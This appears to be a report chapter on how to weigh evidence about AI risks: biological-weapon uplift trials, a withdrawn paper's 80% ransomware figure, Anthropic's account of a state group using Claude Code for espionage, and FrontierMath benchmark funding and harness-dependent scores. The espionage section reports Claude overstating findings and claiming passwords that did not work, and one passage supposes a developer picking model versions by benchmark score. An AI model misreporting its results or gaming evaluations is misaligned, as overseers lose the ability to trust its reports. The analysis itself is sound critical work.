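The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out 15 days before the laboratory trial. It mentions a study of novices, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet reported results and is very probably the same trial. Without those results, the report's main recent evidence on whether people do better with AI than without it was Anthropic's system card.

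The report calls Anthropic's test a "real-world uplift study", which fits its definition of a study that compares how well people perform with and without AI. But many readers will assume it involved laboratory work. Anthropic warns that text-based trials such as this one are "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

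They also call the help from AI "substantial", which is reasonable for a ratio of 2.53. However, the passage doesn't mention that the ratio was below Anthropic's own limit for acceptable risk, or that every participant made critical errors. Its warning about small samples covers only earlier studies, although Anthropic's groups had just eight to ten people each.

The heading above the passage more carefully calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed". An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), was better still, describing the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested". A more accurate version of the disputed sentence would be only slightly longer: "In a small trial by Anthropic, novices with AI wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but all of them made critical errors."

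### How the weighing rule changes the conclusion

An assessor could have all of this evidence and still reach different conclusions, depending on the rule for weighing it.

| Weighing rule | Evidence that matters most | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Developers can't rule out significant help to novices | Keep the safeguards |
| Preference for randomized trials | Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models probably gave novices no large advantage in the laboratory, though a moderate one is possible |
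| Preference for the newest model | Developers' 2026 system cards | Leading models may now give real help with known weapons, according to their developers |

Righetti's laboratory trial does little to change the precautionary conclusion, since it doesn't rule out a doubling. In his post for METR, he argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them. Filters probably take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. But when a filter blocks a biologist's question by mistake, the biologist loses a useful tool.

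Even an assessor who prefers randomized trials has to consider the laboratory trial's limitations. Under GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, the trial's rating would start high and then be lowered because the estimate is imprecise and harmless tasks are only indirect evidence about weapons. Anthropic's test would start with a lower rating because the card calls it a "controlled trial" but doesn't mention random assignment.

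Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small for firm comparisons.

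Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, respondents gave a median of 0.7%. They treated the actual trial as relevant but far from decisive, which seems right for a study with nine successes.

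An assessment that prefers evidence about the newest models avoids treating a trial of 2025 models as a test of 2026 models, but it also leaves most of the judgment to the developers.

How to weigh this evidence depends on the decision. A company choosing whether to keep its filters should lean towards caution, while an official who needs an estimate of how much AI helped novices in 2025 should rely mainly on the laboratory trial. Caution matters more for models that anyone can download, because Righetti's proposal to check benchmarks with periodic trials assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release, and a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

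### Newer models without a newer trial

Laboratory trials are slow compared with AI development. Righetti counts four launches of leading models during his trial, and the results came out about six months after the last session. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, but took a team of four more than a year. He recommends perhaps two such trials a year.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected that repeating the first trial would show a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures are guesses by people who had mostly overestimated the first result and may then have overcorrected.

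Developers' claims have become stronger in the meantime. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that this model had probably crossed CB-1. The summary adds that Anthropic's policy, as revised in February 2026, relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk. In 2025 the company had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger from Opus 4, and no new laboratory trial supports the stronger claim.

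In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and added protections for both, according to gentic.news. The outlet argues that this approach has a built-in bias towards "not crossed", because evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is so hard to get. The added protections reduce the harm from such a bias, but an outside assessment that copies only the finding would make the model look safer than Anthropic's precautions suggest.

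The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its summary of these evaluations by saying that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. This comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but any conclusion drawn from it can be no more reliable than the earlier assessment of Fable 5.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could give a moderately resourced team a lot of help even if it couldn't replace those specialists. An assessor comparing "CB-2 not crossed" in two system cards needs to check that both use the same definition.

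## AI-enabled cyberattacks: figures from security vendors and AI companies

Researchers can't run randomized trials on real criminals, so most of the evidence on AI in cyberattacks comes from security vendors, who see attacks from the victims' side, and AI companies, who see attackers using their models. Each group produced a widely quoted claim in 2025. In April, a working paper by the vendor Safe Security and researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. In these attacks, criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. In November, Anthropic reported that spies had used its model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign.

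MIT Sloan withdrew the working paper later that year. Nobody has refuted Anthropic's account, but outsiders can't check most of it either.

### Where the 80% came from

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) came from "AI-enabled" criminal groups. Its executive summary made the stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

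The researchers labelled eight groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, without checking each attack for signs of AI. The result would therefore be 80.83% however often the groups used AI. If they had used it in only one attack in 20, the real share of attacks involving AI would have been about 4%.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited beside the group's name |
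|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security vendor's blog post |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security vendor's web page |
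| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Security vendor's report on "AI-powered ransomware" |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** | |

The denominator is also wrong. The 2,811 attacks are the 2024 total for just these ten groups, which Siegel and colleagues list in a table of "AI associated" ransomware groups. They divided the attacks of eight supposedly AI-associated groups by the attacks of ten. Under the table's label, all ten groups count as AI-associated, so the share should have been 100%. The calculation can't show AI's share of all ransomware because it leaves out every other group, including Clop, whose software they describe elsewhere as AI-powered. They also say the 2,811 attacks cover 2023 and 2024, but the total for those two years is 5,562.

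Siegel and colleagues never define "AI-enabled" or explain how they decided which groups qualified. They list an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, beside four of the eight groups. Those four account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. Gooding writes for a security vendor too, but anyone can check the claim by searching the advisories.

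### The critics and the withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont led the criticism in October 2025. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* quotes him as saying that the paper describes almost every major ransomware group as using AI but gives no evidence, and that many groups he monitors do not use it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that other specialists also asked how the researchers had established that AI was involved. Some of the paper's examples are old, such as the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, which Siegel and colleagues call "AI-powered".

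Beaumont also claimed that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his reasoning that companies that respond to attacks still trace most of them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is good evidence about how attackers get in, but attackers could still have used AI for other parts of an attack. The International AI Safety Report quotes the vendor CrowdStrike on a ransomware group that used a destructive script probably written by a language model. Beaumont was right that the paper didn't support its figure, but that doesn't mean the true figure is zero.

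MIT Sloan took the paper down, as TechRadar (*Well, that is awkward*) and other outlets reported. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan kept an accompanying blog post but gave it a more neutral title.

### What the MIT name concealed

Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, including its co-founder Vidit Baxi. Safe Security sells software for managing cyber risk, and the paper recommends AI-driven tools for measuring that risk, citing a Safe Security web page. The paper is therefore a vendor-sponsored study as the term is used here, regardless of who paid for the work.

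The other two authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), the research programme that published the paper. Gooding describes CAMS as a consortium that companies pay to join. In a summary of one of its meetings, CAMS linked to the paper and described a panel that Siegel moderated and that included a speaker from Safe Security.

The paper's front page lists the authors' employers. But a reader who saw only "MIT" would have assumed the paper was more independent than it was, and probably better checked, since working papers usually come out before peer review. The arithmetic and the missing evidence prove the figure wrong, while the commercial interest alone would not.

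### How the figure spread

The claim got stronger as people repeated it. According to Briefly, the MIT Sloan blog post was originally called "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", though the paper had counted attacks by groups, not attacks that used AI. Safe Security wrote in *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* that AI was "automating over 80% of ransomware operations".

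Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on a trade site that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* has nearly the same sentences. Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, directed readers to MIT to download the paper. Someone searching for the figure in September 2025 could have found all of these pages and thought it was well supported, but they all go back to one division.

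Sivesind named Safe Security as a co-author of the study, so readers knew that a vendor was involved. This disclosure didn't help much, because Sivesind vouched for the data in the next sentence. The article still included the figure in July 2026, about eight months after MIT Sloan withdrew the paper.

Siegel and colleagues had themselves used vendor statistics in much the same way in their working paper. They say that AI-generated phishing emails have risen by more than 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from the vendor SlashNext whose title reports a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers all phishing emails, but they present it as a rise in those written by AI. They also say, without giving a source, that AI-linked phishing and deepfake fraud rose by 60% in 2024. Safe Security then wrote that the working paper "documents" this 60% rise.

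### What Anthropic saw in the GTG-1002 campaign

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, Anthropic says that in mid-September it detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

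Anthropic had records of how the group used Claude, which no outsider could have collected. It acknowledges that it could see only that use, so it would have missed anything the attackers did by themselves or with another company's model. It also says that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Claude's record of a break-in is therefore weak evidence that one happened. Anthropic says it "validated" the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how. It notified affected organisations, and some of them may have confirmed the damage.

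The estimate of 80 to 90% also has an unclear denominator, because Anthropic doesn't say what it counted. In one example from its report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share of that work would be 86% to 99%. Its share would be much lower if each important decision counted equally, since people made most of those decisions. It would also be lower if the total included the time people spent building the system that ran Claude.

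Anthropic also first wrote in its online announcement that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The company deserves credit for a dated public correction, but the error had made the attack sound far more dramatic, and outsiders had no logs to check it against. Even the corrected speed is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests when it says that the pace "proves" Claude was working autonomously, because ordinary software can send several requests a second without making any decisions.

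### What the critics wanted

Most of the criticism was about Anthropic not publishing any indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the company had also given no hint of its evidence for attributing the attack. The news site BleepingComputer, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information.

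Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them to the public. Publishing them may identify victims or warn the attackers. The indicators might also have been of limited use, because the group relied mostly on widely available tools that, as Beaumont pointed out, defenders can already detect. But if the indicators are only shared privately, the public cannot check the report unless one of the recipients says what it found.

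Another critic, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Anthropic did stand to gain from the report, which shows that Claude is powerful and recommends it for cyber defence. But Anthropic also had to admit that spies had misused its product for serious attacks. As with the alarming company reports in the earlier worked example, this admission deserves some weight, but less than if Anthropic had nothing to gain from causing alarm.

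The claims in the report don't all need the same amount of trust.

| Anthropic's claim | Who else could confirm it | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| A group misused Claude against about 30 organisations | The organisations and authorities it notified | The number and types of targets |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | The victims | No names and no exact count |
| The group worked for the Chinese state | Intelligence agencies and other security firms | A level of confidence, but no evidence |
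| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Someone with access to Anthropic's logs | An estimate without a unit |

Anthropic's claim of misuse is the most believable, because the company observed the misuse directly and several outside parties could have contradicted the claim. An assessor has much less reason to repeat the attribution to China or the percentage without naming Anthropic as the source.

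### What Anthropic has added since

No victim or government appears to have published its own investigation of GTG-1002. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malware research, links to Anthropic's report and lists other Anthropic reports as related reading. Readers who don't follow the link can mistake an entry like this for corroboration.

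In 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity, and explained how it had found them. The most common use was offensive tooling such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

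That comes to about 560 accounts. Readers know which group the percentage describes, and that alone makes it a better statistic than the 80%. But it covers only users Anthropic caught, and skilled attackers may be harder to catch. It also doesn't measure what share of the world's cyberattacks involves AI. A headline such as "two thirds of hackers use AI to write malware" would repeat the ransomware paper's mistake.

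Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report includes snippets of malicious code and of the attackers' prompts. Outside specialists can examine these snippets, which is an improvement on the GTG-1002 report, though Anthropic chose which ones to show.

### Comparing the two sources

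Anthropic had direct evidence of the event it described, while Siegel and colleagues had no evidence for most of the attacks they counted in the ransomware paper. An assessor who judged these sources by who published them would probably make the mistake of trusting the paper more, because it had a university's name on it and Anthropic was describing its own product.

But critics could refute the ransomware paper partly because it included its counts and references. Anthropic published very little that could have proved its report wrong, so the lack of a refutation isn't strong evidence that every detail is right. A rule that favours sources nobody has refuted would reward companies for publishing less.

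The sources also address different questions. If Anthropic's account is accurate, GTG-1002 shows that attackers have used an AI model to do much of the work of an intrusion. It can't show how often this happens, and neither could 20 more such cases without a rough estimate of how many attacks didn't involve AI. The ransomware paper tried and failed to measure how often attackers use AI, which officials need to know to set budgets.

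### How the International AI Safety Report used company claims

The cyberattack section of the 2026 International AI Safety Report relies heavily on companies' claims, and it attributes some more clearly than others. It doesn't use the 80% figure.

| Claim in the cyberattack section | How the text presents it | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent helped find a serious flaw in widely used database software | Names Google's agent | Google and a US government database of flaws |
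| An attacker automated 80 to 90% of an intrusion | Attributes it to "one AI developer" | Anthropic |
| Researchers found experimental malware that uses an AI service while running | Attributes it to "security researchers" | Google |
| Underground markets sell AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware | States it as fact | Anthropic and Google |

Only the claim about the database flaw has a source outside the companies, a government entry. That entry is good evidence that the flaw exists, but not of how much the AI agent contributed to finding it. The claim about underground markets may well be true, since two companies reported it separately, but someone reading only the text would not know that both sell AI.

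Naming the source works best when it tells readers what data the source had. "One AI developer reported" is better than nothing, but "Anthropic estimated from its own records" would also make clear that the figure is an estimate and where it came from. The wrong name can be worse than none, as "MIT researchers found" would have been for the ransomware figure. Bengio and colleagues also leave out Anthropic's admission that Claude overstated its findings, even though that admission would have supported their point in the same section that AI systems make errors in long operations.

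Bengio and colleagues weigh vendor statistics more carefully in their table of threat trends. Separate columns cover whether a type of attack is increasing, what evidence there is that attackers use AI, and whether AI contributed to the increase. In the row on data theft, for example, vendors report that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% and that the data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%. The next column gives examples of criminals using AI, but Bengio and colleagues still conclude that AI's contribution to the trend "appears to be limited" and is probably secondary to other causes. The ransomware paper did not assess AI's contribution separately and treated any link between a group and AI as a cause of all the group's attacks.

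A heading in the table says the use of AI in phishing is "confirmed", but one of the quotations under it is Microsoft's statement that a rise in attacks "may reflect" the use of AI, which is not confirmation. Other sources in the same row make firmer claims, so the conclusion may still be right.

### What would let outsiders check

For a single event such as GTG-1002, Anthropic could publish indicators of compromise once the victims are safe, or ask an organisation that already has them to say publicly whether they matched activity in its own records. This would help confirm that the attack happened and perhaps who was behind it. It wouldn't confirm that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, because indicators don't show how the attackers divided the work between AI and people. To let others check that figure, Anthropic would have to define what it counted as a unit of work and let an outside reviewer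 examine a sample of the logs, with victims' details removed.

To estimate how common AI-enabled attacks are, researchers need a defined denominator. For ransomware, they would have to sample from all attacks, decide in advance what counts as using AI, and then classify each attack in the sample. Many would be impossible to classify, since AI-written text or code often leaves no clear trace.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 attacks, investigators find good evidence of AI use in 60, have enough records to rule it out in 240, and can't tell in the other 700. The share of attacks that used AI is therefore between 6% and 76%. It is 20% among the 300 they could classify, but that is a fair estimate for the whole sample only if AI was used at a similar rate in the other 700. An assessment should give the whole range, because a vendor could truthfully advertise "up to 76%" and a sceptic could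 cite "only 6% proven" from the same data.

The researchers should also publish the raw data, listing each attack's date, the group responsible and the evidence for or against the use of AI. The list would still be useful if they removed victims' names. Siegel and colleagues published only totals for each group, but readers could still add these up and find that the 2,811 attacks came from just ten groups.

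## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a company it tests

Critics could refute the ransomware paper because it included its counts, but benchmark makers keep their problems secret because a developer might train a model on published answers. Outsiders therefore have to trust whoever holds the problems.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The non-profit Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write them and announced the benchmark in November 2024. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that software can check. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, is research-level. Epoch AI didn't say at first that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to the problems.

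### How the funding became known

When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, it said o3 could solve more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The next-best model had solved 2%. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI as saying that o3 did this in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each problem. Also on 20 December, Epoch AI posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions did not mention OpenAI.

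The news spread in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, Epoch AI had made contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems, but many didn't know who was paying. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

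Some people also objected on safety grounds. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that contributors probably thought they were building a warning system for dangerous AI, when they were really giving a developer a target for improving its models.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the group had made a mistake, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI took more of the blame in a later formal statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

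### What OpenAI owned and what Epoch AI held back

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. OpenAI later paid for harder problems too.

Epoch AI withholds some solutions so that it can test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers the company has never had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the split between shared and withheld solutions as it stood before the benchmark was revised in June 2026.

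| Part of FrontierMath | Unpublished problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The held-out set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it was, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

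Besiroglu also said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. When a commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing, a contributor replied that even a written agreement would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it. OpenAI has said it did not use FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

A developer that promised not to train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten equally good versions each have a 25% chance of solving any one of 180 problems. Luck would typically move each score about three points up or down, and the best of the ten would score about 30% on average. A developer that announced only that score would gain about five points without training on the problems.

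### Why o3 scored 25% in one test and 10% in another

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's test, and that the gap between its score and OpenAI's may be due to better software around the model, more computing power, or a different set of problems. The model had also changed between the two tests.

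| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version before release | Public version |
| Computing power | "Aggressive" settings | Epoch AI's standard limits |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Score | More than 25% | About 10% |

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set still included all 180 earlier problems. At 25%, o3 would have solved 45 of those 180. Even if it had failed all of the other 110 problems, it would have scored 15.5% on the larger set.

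The rest of the gap probably came from differences in the model, software and computing power. ARC Prize, a non-profit that had tested o3 before its release, said that every version OpenAI released used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI's announcement also gave o3 a second score of 10% or less, which fits Epoch AI's result. OpenAI therefore probably did achieve 25%, but with a system that customers couldn't buy.

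Independent tests can also underestimate a model. Newer models kept exceeding Epoch AI's limit on the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) they could use on each problem, so Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025.

### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

If access to the solutions helped OpenAI, its models should do worse on the held-out problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them in Tiers 1 to 3, solving 42% compared with 52% of the other problems. In Tier 4 it did better on them, solving 55% compared with 25% of the others. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the ten-point drop on held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the held-out set is too small to rule out a real benefit from access.

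Anthropic has also outscored OpenAI on the benchmark OpenAI paid for. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both models ran on Epoch AI's standard software. OpenAI's access may still have raised GPT-5.5's score by a few points, but not enough to match Claude Fable 5's.

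Another developer, xAI, paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4. The terms were better, since Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept full control over what it published. Epoch AI reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, but connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong.

The large gap for o3 doesn't seem to be typical of company scores. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores that eight developers had published or endorsed, and found no significant differences. Six of the eight company scores were higher than Epoch AI's, each by less than three points. The comparison covers one model per developer, and its margins of error are wide enough to hide a small exaggeration.

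Larger gaps occur on that test. Anthropic claimed 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the model averaged 55% over 16 runs by Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to different settings, but says testers often don't report which settings they used.

### The 2026 correction and Astra's score

The most serious known flaw in FrontierMath had no apparent connection to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

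The errors had made models look weaker than they were, since a correct answer could count as wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that all scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. A claim of improvement over time, such as the rise from 19% to 88% that the UN panel cited, is therefore reliable only if both scores come from the same version of the benchmark.

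In a smaller correction in January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems. The only models whose scores rose were OpenAI's, which could easily have looked like a favour to the sponsor. But readers have good reason to accept the change, because Epoch AI explained both faults and, for the problem it reworded, retested every model with a Tier 4 score above 10%.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4 in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives a more exact figure of 97.6%, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 unpublished problems. According to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved later that month.

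Tier 4 scores are so high that the test can't show how much better the next model is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) introduces a harder test of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The test also removes the worry about who has the solutions, because nobody had any when Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems.

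### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal software, and the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

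ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than in the Standard harness at the highest. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. The same tester got best scores 37 points apart for the same model on the same day, which is a bigger gap than that between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3.

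ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but harnesses affect other tests too. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone could move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by up to 11 points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's score as 99.9%. News outlets then compared it with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Standard harness. TNW points out the error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits to having made it too. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra's 99.9% doesn't show that it is ahead of its rivals.

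OpenAI also changed five scores in its post after publishing it, according to a Fortune investigation that TNW describes. One was the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points. That may be true, but a company isn't a good source for a competitor's score when an outside tester has one.

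### Which figure a risk assessment should cite

The right score to cite depends on the claim. In a risk assessment, citing the lowest score from an independent tester can be less cautious than citing a higher one, because a low score makes a model look less dangerous.

| Claim | Figure to cite |
|---|---|
| How Astra compares with other models on unfamiliar games | 62.7%, alongside their scores in the Standard harness |
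| What a skilled user could get out of Astra on these games | 99.9%, with the Provider Adapter |
| What customers could do with o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025 | About 10%, from Epoch AI's test |
| What OpenAI could do with o3 in December 2024 | More than 25%, according to OpenAI |
| How well Astra solves hard problems with known answers | 97.6%, on the corrected Tier 4 |
| How well Astra settles open mathematical questions alone | 3%, on FrontierMath Erdős |

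The figure for skilled users matters most when assessing misuse. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. But according to TNW, it relies on documented features available to any developer who uses OpenAI's models, which would include an attacker with an account.

Neither ARC-AGI-3 figure supports a claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize says it isn't making that claim, and that its games are less complex and open-ended than the real world.

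### Evaluation Cards

Few scores get as much scrutiny as these. In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, released a tool that runs basic checks on thousands of scores. *Evaluation Cards* describes how the tool combines data on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Anka Reuel, one of the paper's lead authors, also criticised the evidence behind Astra's launch. TNW reports that she and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

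The tool attaches four signals to the evidence.

| Signal | What it checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on a model's output and, for AI agents, the harness | Ignores hardware and other technical details |
| Completeness | How many of 28 items of documentation exist for a benchmark | Doesn't measure how rigorous the test was |
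| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to | Relies on what testers say about their relationship with the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed | Uses one threshold for every test and ignores chance variation |

The comparability signal should flag cases like Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores and direct readers to the harness. But the 5% threshold is too strict for small tests. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 41 problems, the scores from two properly conducted runs would differ by more than five percentage points over half the time.

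The provenance signal would help less with FrontierMath because, like the International AI Safety Report's asterisk, it does not show who paid for a benchmark. A score from Epoch AI would therefore count as third-party.

Across the collection, 96.5% of the model and test combinations lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of models and benchmarks. For these pairs, outsiders gave an average of only 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers gave none.

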